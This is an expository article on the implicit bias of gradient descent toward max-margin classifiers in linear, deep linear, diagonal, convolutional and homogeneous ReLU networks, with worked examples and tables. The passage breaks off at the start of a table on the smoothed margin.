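# Implicit bias of gradient descent in homogeneous and deep linear networks

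## How training selects one classifier among many: the linear case

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples, and each step of gradient descent moves the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and these settings can produce very different outputs for inputs outside the training set. Gradient descent arrives at one of them, even when the loss contains no penalty favouring it over the rest. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of the algorithm.

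The best-developed theory of implicit bias for classification networks concerns the margin, which is roughly how far the training examples lie on the correct side of the classifier's boundary. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent drifts towards classifiers with a large margin. How much can be proved about this depends on the network. There is a complete theorem for linear classifiers, the simplest case, and it contains most of the ideas behind the results for deeper networks.

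### Why the weights grow without limit

The training set has n examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ that is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of the inner product w·xᵢ. The product yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is positive exactly when the prediction is right, and it grows as the correct prediction becomes more confident. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly.

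Training minimises the total loss R(w) = Σ ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ), where ℓ is a decreasing function. Two common choices are the exponential loss, ℓ(u) = e^(−u), and the logistic loss, ℓ(u) = ln(1 + e^(−u)), which nearly equals the exponential loss when u is large. The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification networks, extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. All of these losses are exponentially tailed, meaning they decay like an exponential as a correct prediction grows more confident.

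Now suppose w classifies everything correctly. Doubling w doubles every output, so every term of the loss falls. Repeated doubling brings the loss as close to zero as we like, but no finite w makes it zero, so there is no minimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that there is no finite stationary point either. If v separates the data, the inner product of v with the gradient of R is a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. Yet gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero. This can only happen if all the outputs, and therefore the weights, go to infinity.

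This lack of convergence hardly matters for prediction, because multiplying w by a positive number changes no predicted label. The decision boundary depends only on the direction w/‖w‖. The question is therefore whether that direction has a limit (directional convergence) and, if so, which one.

The squared loss, which penalises the distance between an output and a target value, has finite minimisers. On a linear problem with many exact solutions, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. The solution it reaches depends on the starting point, and the theory differs from that for losses without finite minimisers.

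### Margins, the max-margin problem and the KKT conditions

The definitions are easiest to give once, in a form that also covers deeper networks. Write θ for all the weights together and f(θ; x) for the network's output on input x. The network is homogeneous of degree L if

f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x) for every c > 0.

A linear classifier has degree 1; a deep linear network, which stacks L weight layers with no nonlinearity between them, has degree L. The margin of θ is the smallest value of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) over the training examples. It is positive when every example is on the right side, but one can inflate it just by scaling up the weights. To compare directions fairly, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, divided by the scale:

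normalised margin = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L.

The norm here is Euclidean, although *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same definition for an arbitrary norm. For a linear classifier that separates the data, the normalised margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

The max-margin problem is to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i. Along any direction that classifies every example correctly, the shortest vector that meets the constraints has margin exactly 1, so its norm is the normalised margin raised to the power −1/L. Minimising the norm therefore selects the direction with the largest normalised margin.

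For linear classifiers, the hard-margin support vector machine, a method decades older than the theory of implicit bias, solves this constrained problem directly. The version here has no intercept, so the boundary passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input restores an intercept b, but as Soudry and colleagues point out, gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the usual support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖².

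Solutions of a constrained problem like this one satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. A weight vector θ is a KKT point of the max-margin problem if it meets the constraints and there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ) and λᵢ (yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) − 1) = 0 for every i,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. In words: the weight vector is a non-negative combination of the directions that would raise each example's output on the correct side, and only examples that sit exactly at the constraint contribute. In the linear case the gradient is just xᵢ, so the solution is a non-negative combination of the closest examples, with their labels as signs. These closest examples are the support vectors. The linear problem is also convex, so every KKT point is the true optimum. Lyu and Li note that this fails for deep networks, where a KKT point need not have the largest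 margin.

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇R(θ). It follows the same negative gradient without the error from finite steps, which makes it much easier to solve by hand.

### Why the closest examples decide the direction

Let ŵ be the solution of the linear max-margin problem. Soudry and colleagues proved that for linearly separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, any starting point and any fixed step size below a threshold, gradient descent behaves as

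w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t).

For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. In exceptional datasets, where some support vector has a multiplier of zero, it can grow, but no faster than ln ln t. In both cases ŵ ln t grows faster than ρ(t), so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point or the step size.

Suppose the loss is exponential and the weight vector w points approximately in a fixed direction u while its length g grows. Each example then contributes yᵢxᵢ to the gradient descent step, weighted by approximately exp(−g yᵢ u·xᵢ). This weight is largest for the examples closest to the decision boundary, those with the smallest yᵢ u·xᵢ, and its ratio to the weight of any more distant example increases with g. The gradient therefore comes to consist almost entirely of contributions from the closest examples. Because w is the sum of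 all past steps and its length goes to infinity, the early steps become negligible, so u must be a non-negative combination of the vectors yᵢxᵢ for the closest examples. Rescaled to have margin 1, u satisfies the KKT conditions of the support vector machine.

This sketch assumes that a limiting direction exists. The full proof substitutes ŵ ln t into the update rule and bounds the remainder, ρ(t). A support vector has output about ln t at time t, so its contribution to the gradient is about 1/t, and these contributions sum to about ln t over time. An example whose output under ŵ is k > 1 contributes about t^(−k), which has a finite sum, so it can change ρ(t) but not the limiting direction.

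The rate at which the loss falls follows from an equally short calculation, which Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, sets out for gradient flow. Scale the inputs to length at most 1, average the exponential loss over the examples, and let γ be the largest achievable normalised margin. Then the gradient's length lies between γR and R. Under gradient flow R falls at a rate equal to the gradient's length squared, so that rate lies between γ²R² and R². Integrating gives

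1/(1/R(0) + t) ≤ R(t) ≤ 1/(1/R(0) + γ²t).

The loss is therefore of order 1/t. The error in the direction is of order 1/ln t for almost every dataset, and so is the gap between the current normalised margin and the best one. Soudry and colleagues constructed an example showing that these rates are tight.

### A calculation with two examples

Take two positive examples, (1, 0) and (0, 2), with the exponential loss and gradient flow from w = (0, 0). The total loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), so the two weights evolve separately:

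dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂),

with solutions

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

The max-margin solution here is the shortest w with w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1. This is ŵ = (1, ½), with multipliers 1 and ¼ and a normalised margin of 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. The limiting ratio w₂/w₁ should therefore be 0.5.

| Time t | Training loss | w₂/w₁ | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.161 | 0.653 |
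| 100 | 0.012 | 0.649 | 0.839 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.550 | 0.876 |
| limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.894 |

The flow starts in the direction (1, 2), the sum of the two examples, which favours the longer one. Both examples are classified correctly from the first instant, so the training error is already zero while the direction turns from a slope of 2 towards 0.5.

The convergence is also slow. Between t = 100 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of about ten thousand, while the shortfall in the margin shrinks only by a factor of three, in inverse proportion to ln t. For large t the ratio is close to 0.5 + ln 2/ln t, so it doesn't come within 0.01 of the limit until t is about 10³⁰.

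The example also confirms the finer part of the theorem. Subtracting ŵ ln t from the solution leaves a remainder that tends to ρ = (0, ln 2). Soudry and colleagues give a formula for this limit when the support vectors span the data. For gradient flow, it requires exp(−xᵢ·ρ) to equal the multiplier of each support vector xᵢ. Here the two values are e⁰ = 1 and e^(−2 ln 2) = ¼, which match the multipliers.

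### What the slow rate means in practice

Soudry and colleagues show that if the max-margin classifier misclassifies even one held-out example, the logistic loss on the held-out set must grow at least as fast as ln t. This happens because the classifier becomes more confident about everything, including its mistakes, as the weights grow. Meanwhile the margin is still slowly improving, and the held-out error rate may be falling. A rising validation loss is therefore a poor reason to stop training, and they recommend watching the error rate instead.

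They illustrated this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. This pattern is consistent with the theorem, although the theorem does not cover such a network. Most of the drop in validation error came by epoch 400, when it was 9.1% and training error was 0.07%. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with training error at zero, validation error went from 8.92% to 8.9%, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that long training after a perfect fit improves accuracy much.

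Part of the reason may be that the direction becomes roughly right well before it becomes exactly right. Bao found in simulations that the direction levels off much sooner than the norm, and proved a bound for this early stage. The bound guarantees only a cosine with the max-margin direction of about γ in general and √γ on favourable data. With γ = 0.1, even the √γ bound is roughly 0.32, an angle of more than 70 degrees, which is much weaker alignment than the simulations show.

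The logarithmic rate comes from using a fixed step size, not from the max-margin solution itself. The gradient shrinks with the loss, so the updates become very small. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, divided each step by the size of the gradient and obtained a margin gap of order ln t/√t. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), later work has reduced this to 1/t, and to ln t/t² with acceleration.

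### Why the tail of the loss matters

Everything above depends on the exponential loss, under which an example with twice the output of another has a pull that is smaller by an ever-growing factor. If the loss instead equals 1/u for large u, an example with output u has a pull of 1/u². An example with twice the output then has a quarter of the pull however long training continues, so distant examples never drop out.

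In the two-example problem with the loss 1/u, the flow obeys dw₁/dt = 1/w₁² and dw₂/dt = 1/(2w₂²) once the outputs are large. Both weights therefore grow like the cube root of t, and the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to (½)^(1/3), or about 0.794. The normalised margin at that limit is 0.783, while the maximum possible is 0.894, so training converges to a direction that does not maximise the margin.

With many examples, the margin can fall much further below the best possible. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) showed this for losses that decay like u^(−b). For each b, they constructed datasets of n examples on which the best margin is a constant but training ends at a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)), which is 1/√n for b = 1. This happens because enough distant examples together outweigh the few close ones.

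The proof by Ji and colleagues uses the regularisation path, which is defined without reference to any training algorithm. For each B, take the weight vector with the lowest loss among those of norm at most B. These vectors trace out the path as B grows. Ji and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers and any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, gradient descent and the regularisation path converge to the same direction whenever either converges to a direction. On separable data, the implicit bias of gradient descent therefore matches the effect of an explicit bound on the norm as that bound goes to infinity. The shared direction depends on the loss function, and for losses with an exponential tail it is always the maximum-margin direction.

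Nacson and colleagues found that losses without an exactly exponential tail can also lead to the max-margin direction, provided the tail falls faster than every power of u and does not oscillate, and the directions of the weights and gradients converge. This includes losses whose slope decays like exp(−u^ν) for any ν > 0. Lighter tails do not speed up convergence. With a slope of exp(−u²), the gradient shrinks so fast that the norm of the weights grows only like √(ln t), and their bound on the margin gap worsens from 1/ln t to 1/√(ln t). With heavier tails, the gap also shrinks no faster than order 1/ln t. Among the losses they analysed, the exponential tail has the best rate for a fixed step size. The theory does not cover the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which is the traditional loss for support vector machines. This loss reaches exactly zero, so without an added penalty gradient descent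 typically stops at a finite solution that depends on where it started.

Whether a limiting direction exists at all also depends on the loss's tail. Ji and colleagues built a smooth, convex, strictly decreasing loss that switches between e^(−u) and 1/u infinitely often. When the switches are placed carefully, the direction of the regularisation path oscillates forever, so by their equivalence theorem the direction of gradient descent has no limit.

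## How depth changes the margin in linear networks

A deep linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and a single output computes W_L ⋯ W₁x, which equals β·x for β = (W_L ⋯ W₁)ᵀ. Stacking layers therefore adds no new classifiers. But gradient descent adjusts the layers instead of β itself, and this can change which classifier it converges to, depending on how the layers are connected.

### Two weights

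The smallest deep linear network has one weight per layer and computes a·b·x. Take a single training example, x = 1 with label +1, and let g = −ℓ′(ab), which is positive. Gradient flow is then

da/dt = g b and db/dt = g a.

Both a² and b² change at the rate 2gab, so a² − b² never changes. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 1, this difference stays at 3. The network has degree 2, so its normalised margin is ab/(a² + b²).

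| b | a | Output ab | Exponential loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 2.646 | 5.29 | 0.0050 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 3.464 | 10.39 | 0.00003 | 0.495 |
| limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | 0.5 |

As a² and b² grow, the difference of 3 between them becomes relatively small, so b/a rises from 0.5 towards 1, and ab/(a² + b²) is largest when the two weights are equal. The network always predicts the sign of x, so its decision boundary never moves, and the whole rise in the normalised margin comes from the two weights becoming closer in size. In a deep network, the normalised margin depends both on how well β separates the data and on how large a parameter norm the layers use to produce β.

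### The conservation law between layers

The same calculation works for matrices. Let g now be the negative gradient of the training loss with respect to β, which is a combination of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with positive coefficients. By the chain rule, layer k moves according to

dWₖ/dt = (W_L ⋯ Wₖ₊₁)ᵀ gᵀ (Wₖ₋₁ ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

Multiply this on the right by Wₖᵀ, and multiply the corresponding equation for layer k + 1 on the left by Wₖ₊₁ᵀ. The two results are the same matrix. Adding that matrix to its transpose gives the rate of change of WₖWₖᵀ and also of Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁, so

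Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ stays constant.

The diagonal entries imply that, for each hidden unit, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights never changes. Summing over the units shows that ‖Wₖ₊₁‖² − ‖Wₖ‖² is constant too, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, credit the law to *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018). They credit the version for norms in ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, u), to *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018).

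The derivation does not depend on the loss function, so the law also holds for the squared loss. Under exponentially tailed losses, however, the weights grow without limit, and this growth makes the law a strong constraint on the layers.

### Why growing layers become rank one and align

Any matrix is a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where the singular values σ are non-negative and the singular vectors u and v have length 1. The matrix sends each input direction v to the output direction u and stretches it by σ. A rank-one matrix has only one such term.

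Because the network has one output, its last layer W_L is a single row, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. By the conservation law, the layer below satisfies W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = W_LᵀW_L + C for a fixed matrix C. As the weights grow, C becomes negligible, so one singular value of W_{L−1} grows while the others stay bounded. Its leading left singular vector also aligns increasingly with W_Lᵀ. The same argument then applies to layer L − 2, and so on down to the first layer.

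Ji and Telgarsky quantified this. In every layer, the squares of all the singular values except the largest sum to at most D, a number that depends only on the starting weights. If D = 3, then once a layer's squared Frobenius norm reaches 100, the square of its largest singular value is at least 97. The squared cosine between the leading output direction of one layer and the leading input direction of the next is at least 1 minus a constant divided by the squared leading singular value, so it tends to 1 as that singular value grows. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the result as a bias towards weight matrices of minimal rank.

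These results require the layers to grow, which Ji and Telgarsky also prove. They assume linearly separable data and a continuously differentiable loss that decreases strictly to zero as predictions become more confidently correct and grows without bound as they become more confidently wrong. The starting point must not be a stationary point, and its loss must not exceed that of the classifier β = 0. Both conditions hold if the first layer starts at zero and the product of the other layers is nonzero.

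Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If the two-weight network starts from a = 1 and b = −1, then a² − b² = 0, and the flow moves along the line b = −a towards the origin, where both gradients vanish. The output therefore never becomes positive. The condition isn't always necessary, though. From a = 2 and b = −1, the loss also starts too high, but b rises through zero and training succeeds.

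Under these assumptions, the training loss tends to zero and every layer's norm tends to infinity. The proof uses alignment to establish convergence of the loss:

1. As long as the weights stay in a bounded region, the gradient for the first layer stays above some positive size. The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so the flow must eventually leave every bounded region.
2. The differences between the layers' squared norms are constant, so if one layer grows without limit, they all do.
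3. Large layers could still have a small product if they cancelled one another. Alignment rules this out, so W_L ⋯ W₂ becomes large.
4. If the loss stayed above some positive level, g would stay above some positive size as well. Multiplied by the large product W_L ⋯ W₂, it would give the first layer a large gradient for an infinite time, and the loss would have to fall below zero.

Ji and Telgarsky obtained the same limits for ordinary gradient descent with the logistic loss, but only for step sizes that shrink as the weights grow. If R bounds the norms of the L layers, their step size is proportional to 1/R^(2L−2), so doubling R in a four-layer network makes the step size 64 times smaller. They did not prove a rate of convergence.

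### Why a fully connected network ends at the same classifier

In a fully connected network, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A short calculation shows where β must point if the directions of the weights and of g settle down. Write q = (W_L ⋯ W₂)ᵀ, so that β = W₁ᵀq. The first layer moves according to dW₁/dt = q gᵀ. Once q and g have settled in direction, the accumulated updates make W₁ approximately c q gᵀ for some growing number c, and so

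β = W₁ᵀq ≈ c‖q‖² g.

The classifier therefore points in the same direction as g. As in the single-layer case, only the closest examples contribute to g in the limit, so β converges in direction to the solution of the ordinary support vector machine at any depth. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives essentially this proof.

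Ji and Telgarsky reached the same conclusion without assuming that any direction converges. They split the first layer, W₁, into the part along the max-margin direction and the part perpendicular to it. For the exponential or logistic loss, they showed that once the perpendicular part of β exceeds a fixed bound, gradient flow can no longer increase the perpendicular part of W₁. If the perpendicular part remained a substantial share of W₁ as W₁ grew, alignment would push the perpendicular part of β past that bound, and the perpendicular part of W₁ would stop growing. Since W₁ keeps growing, the perpendicular share must shrink to zero. This argument holds for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the input space, a condition that Ji and Telgarsky (2020) later removed in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

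The same answer follows from asking what β costs in weights. The length of β is at most the product of the layers' norms. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of the L squared norms is at least L times the L-th root of their product. Hence

‖W₁‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖² ≥ L‖β‖^(2/L),

with equality exactly when the layers have rank one, align with their neighbours and have equal norms. The minimum cost depends only on the length of β and increases with it, so minimising the norm of all the weights subject to the margin constraints is the same as minimising ‖β‖. If γ is the largest margin that a linear classifier of length 1 can achieve, the largest normalised margin of the network is γ/L^(L/2). For two layers this is γ/2, which gives the limit of 0.5 in the two-weight example.

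The limit does not depend on depth here, partly because the network has a single output. With several outputs, W_L has several rows and the conservation law no longer forces rank one. Gunasekar and colleagues note that earlier results on matrix problems imply a different limit for two fully connected layers with several outputs, one that maximises the margin relative to the sum of the singular values of the combined matrix. A single layer maximises the margin relative to the square root of the sum of squared entries. They expect deeper networks to favour low rank more strongly, but do not prove it.

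### Alignment outside linear networks

Ji and Telgarsky looked for the same effect in AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutions and ReLU units, which they trained on CIFAR-10. For each of its last three layers, they tracked the largest singular value of the weight matrix divided by its Frobenius norm. This ratio equals 1 for a rank-one matrix, and its lowest possible values for these layers are about 0.03, 0.016 and 0.32. The measured ratios were well above these minimums, though they describe the effect as a reduced form of alignment. The ratio measures how close each layer is to rank one but doesn't test whether neighbouring layers share directions.

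Some nonlinear networks can be analysed by reducing them to linear ones. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies data in which inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes do not. When the starting weights are small, each active unit first turns towards the examples of one class. The network then behaves like a separate two-layer linear network for each class, and by the theorem for linear networks, each of these converges to the max-margin direction for its class.

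*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) derives alignment from depth instead of from growing weights. When the set of active units in a ReLU-type network is fixed, the network's matrix of derivatives is a product of layer matrices. At random starting weights, the gaps between this product's leading singular values widen exponentially with depth. The paper proves that wide enough gaps force the singular vectors to align, even if the layers do not start balanced.

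### Diagonal networks: a separate chain for each coordinate

A diagonal network has far fewer connections than a fully connected one. Each input coordinate passes through its own chain of L weights, and the output is the sum over the chains. Coordinate j of the classifier is therefore a product, βⱼ = w₁ⱼw₂ⱼ ⋯ w_Lⱼ. The network can still represent every linear classifier, but the minimum weight norm each one requires is generally different than in a fully connected network.

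To find the cost, fix βⱼ and minimise the sum of squares of the L weights in its chain. The mean of L squares is at least their geometric mean, so

w₁ⱼ² + ⋯ + w_Lⱼ² ≥ L (w₁ⱼ² ⋯ w_Lⱼ²)^(1/L) = L|βⱼ|^(2/L).

Equality holds when all the weights in the chain have the same size, |βⱼ|^(1/L). The minimum cost of the whole classifier is therefore

L (|β₁|^(2/L) + ⋯ + |β_d|^(2/L)),

where d is the number of coordinates. Minimising this is the same as minimising the ℓ_{2/L} penalty, the sum in brackets raised to the power L/2. At depth 1 this is the Euclidean norm, and at depth 2 it is the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values. Beyond depth 2 the exponent is below 1 and the penalty is no longer convex.

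The sum in brackets is 1 for β = (1, 0) at any depth. For β = (½, ½), it is 0.5 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2 and 1.41 at depth 4. A single layer is biased towards spreading the weight over both coordinates, while a four-layer diagonal network is biased towards putting it all on one. Depth therefore biases diagonal networks towards sparse classifiers, in which most coordinates are zero. A fully connected network has no such bias, because the minimum weight norm it needs to represent β depends only on the length of β.

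### Convolutional networks: sparsity in frequency

Gunasekar and colleagues found that convolutional networks behave the same way after a change of coordinates. Each of the first L − 1 layers slides a filter along the input, wrapping around from the end to the beginning, and the last layer is an ordinary weight vector. The filters are full-width, with as many weights as the input has coordinates.

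The discrete Fourier transform writes a vector as a combination of waves of different frequencies, and it turns this kind of convolution into multiplication at each frequency. Each Fourier coefficient of β is therefore the product of the layers' coefficients at that frequency, as in a diagonal network. The transform preserves lengths, so the weights have the same norm before and after it, and gradient descent takes equivalent steps. The penalty is therefore ℓ_{2/L} on the Fourier coefficients of β, and training favours classifiers that combine only a few frequencies.

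For two layers, the limit is provably the classifier with the smallest ℓ₁ penalty that satisfies the margin constraints. For deeper networks, the limit has been proved only to be a first-order stationary point, which is a much weaker guarantee when the exponent is below 1. In that case, the stationarity condition constrains only the nonzero coefficients, so a zero coefficient satisfies it automatically, even if making that coefficient nonzero would allow a classifier with a much smaller penalty.

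A diagonal network trained on the single positive example (1, 2) shows the difference. Suppose all the weights in chain j start at the same positive value, aⱼ(0), and measure time by s, the accumulated slope of the loss. At depth 2, the weights satisfy daⱼ/ds = xⱼaⱼ. Both chains grow exponentially, the second twice as fast, so the direction of β tends to (0, 1), which is optimal. At depth 3, the weights satisfy daⱼ/ds = xⱼaⱼ² and become infinite at s = 1/(xⱼaⱼ(0)). If the first chain starts more than twice as large as the second, its weights become infinite first, and the direction of β tends to (1, 0). Scaled to margin 1, this classifier is a stationary point, but its penalty sum is 1, compared with 0.63 for (0, ½).

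### What Gunasekar and colleagues had to assume

Their theorems cover the exponential loss and almost all separable datasets and starting points. They also rest on assumptions about how training turns out:

- The training loss tends to zero.
- The weights converge in direction, to a classifier with a positive margin.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to β converges in direction.
- For convolutional networks, the phase of each Fourier coefficient of β converges, even if the coefficient becomes negligible relative to the others.

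Nobody can check these before training, and the start at a = 1, b = −1 shows that the first can fail. They also do not imply one another. In a diagonal network, the gradient for a weight in chain j is gⱼ times the product of the other weights in that chain. If the chain becomes negligible, so can its weight gradients, even while gⱼ keeps changing. The weights may then converge in direction even if g does not.

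### A common framework for the architectures

Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, write all these networks in one form. For two layers, the output is v₁ᵀM(x)v₂, where v₁ and v₂ contain the weights and M(x) is a matrix whose entries are linear in the input. The architecture determines M. For a diagonal network, M(x) has the coordinates of x on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With L layers, M(x) is a tensor (an array with L indices) that multiplies L weight vectors.

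Gradient flow for two layers is dv₁/dt = M(g)v₂ and dv₂/dt = M(g)ᵀv₁. If all the directions converge, v₁ must be proportional to M(g)v₂ and v₂ to M(g)ᵀv₁, so by definition they are a pair of singular vectors of M(g). Yun and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any depth, assuming that the loss becomes low enough for the network to classify every example correctly and that g converges in direction. The result does not determine which singular vectors the weights approach. A matrix usually has several pairs, and for tensors with three or more indices, even testing whether a number is a singular value is NP-hard.

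More is known when M(x) has the same singular vectors for every input and its singular values are Sx for some fixed matrix S. The network is a diagonal network in transformed coordinates, and β converges to a stationary point of the ℓ_{2/L} problem in those coordinates. For diagonal networks, S is the identity, and for full-width convolutional networks, it is proportional to the Fourier transform. In principle, a designer who wants sparsity under another transformation could build a network with the corresponding S.

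This version also replaces the assumption that the loss tends to zero with a condition on the starting weights. In the transformed coordinates, every weight in the last layer must start smaller in magnitude than the corresponding weights in the other layers. A zero last layer with random weights elsewhere satisfies this with probability 1. The condition helps because the conservation law keeps the difference in squares constant, so the weights in the other layers can never reach zero and cut off a chain. The result still assumes that g converges in direction. Yun and colleagues claimed to have removed this assumption in an earlier version of the paper, but later withdrew the claim as an error.

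Their framework also covers short filters, which practical convolutional networks use and which the full-width theorem leaves out. For two layers and a single training example, they needed no convergence assumptions, only a condition on the starting weights. The weights approach the leading singular vectors of M(x). Applied to the positive example x = (2, 1, 0, 0), the results give these limiting directions:

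| Filter width | Limiting direction of β |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 4, 1, 2) |
| 4 (full) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Width 1 gives the Euclidean max-margin classifier, and full width keeps only the strongest frequency, which here is the constant component. Width 2 blurs the example by mixing each coordinate with its two neighbours. If neighbouring coordinates of x tended to have opposite signs, the filter would sharpen the differences between them instead. For widths between 1 and the full width, Yun and colleagues could not describe the limit as a max-margin classifier for any commonly used norm.

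They also compared three two-layer networks on a dataset of two points, (1, 2) with label +1 and (0, −3) with label −1. The theory predicts a different classifier for each:

| Two-layer network | Penalty on β | Limiting direction | Distance from boundary to nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Euclidean norm | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Diagonal | ℓ₁ norm | (0, 1) | 2.00 |
| Full-width convolutional | ℓ₁ norm of Fourier coefficients | (1, 1) | 2.12 |

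In the experiment, the three networks followed different paths even when they started from the same β. After two million steps of gradient descent, the training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁵ or lower, but the classifiers still depended noticeably on their starting weights.

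## Why the margin grows in any homogeneous network

The proofs for linear networks analyse the limit of a single vector, β, but a ReLU network has no such vector because its output is not a linear function of its input. Lyu and Li instead found a quantity, the smoothed margin, that never decreases under gradient flow once the training loss is low enough. It closely approximates the normalised margin when the weights are large. The proof that it grows relies mainly on homogeneity and makes no assumption about the network's width or initial weights.

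### What the theorem assumes

The result for gradient flow has four conditions:

- **Regularity.** For each input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights: near any point, it changes by at most a constant times the distance the weights move. The chain rule of calculus must also hold along the path of the weights.
- **Homogeneity.** The output has some degree L > 0 in the weights.
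- **Exponential tail.** The loss is exponential, logistic or of a similar type.
- **Separation.** At some time t₀, the total training loss R is below ℓ(0), the loss on a single example with output zero.

The first condition needs care because a ReLU unit has no derivative at zero. Gradient flow handles this point with a set of substitute gradients: the limits of nearby gradients and all weighted averages of those limits. For the ReLU function, this set contains every slope from 0 to 1. The ordinary chain rule can fail for such sets, but Lyu and Li cite a proof that it holds at almost every moment for nearly all networks in use. The loss then falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, as in a smooth network.

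The threshold ℓ(0) is 1 for the exponential loss and ln 2 for the logistic loss. Every term of the total loss is positive, so if the total is below ℓ(0), each term is too, and the network classifies every training example correctly. The late phase of training begins once the total falls below ℓ(0), and it never ends because gradient flow cannot raise the loss.

A network can classify everything correctly long before it reaches this phase. With 50,000 examples and the logistic loss, the average loss per example must fall below ln 2/50,000, or about 0.000014. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) gives the threshold as 1/n, which is the same condition for an exponential loss averaged over n examples. The theorem assumes that training gets this far. Lyu and Li cite separate results showing that gradient descent can fit the training data if the network is wide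 enough.

### Which networks qualify

Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units qualify as homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and their degree equals the number of layers. Ji and Telgarsky also list max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image. The units can also be leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. A two-layer network with squared ReLU units has degree 3, because the first layer contributes 2 to the degree and the second contributes 1. Deep linear networks are also homogeneous.

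Biases in the first layer preserve homogeneity. If W₁ and b₁ both double, W₁x + b₁ also doubles, which only rescales the input to the later layers. A bias in the second layer of a two-layer network breaks homogeneity, because multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the bias by c and the rest of the output by c². Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also combine terms of different degrees. Sigmoid units satisfy the regularity condition but are not homogeneous.

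*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the growth theorem to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, provided the loss first becomes small enough relative to their deviation from homogeneity.

### The smoothed margin

Write qᵢ = yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) for the output on example i, counted as positive when the prediction is right. Let q_min be the smallest of these, which is the margin, and let ρ = ‖θ‖. For the exponential loss, the smoothed margin is

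γ̃ = ln(1/R) / ρ^L.

It replaces q_min in the normalised margin with ln(1/R). The two are close because the worst example contributes e^(−q_min) to the loss and none of the n examples contributes more:

e^(−q_min) ≤ R ≤ n e^(−q_min).

Taking logarithms and dividing by ρ^L gives

normalised margin − (ln n)/ρ^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ normalised margin.

With 50,000 examples, ln n is about 10.8. If ρ^L has reached 1,000, the smoothed margin is at most 0.011 below the normalised margin, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the weights grow.

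The smoothing is necessary because the normalised margin can fall. In the earlier linear problem with positive examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), the starting point w = (2, 1) already points in the max-margin direction. Both outputs equal 2, so the examples have the same loss, but the longer one contributes a gradient twice as large. The flow therefore begins by turning away from that direction. The solution is w₁ = ln(e² + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(e² + 4t).

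| Time t | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin | Largest possible gap, (ln 2)/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
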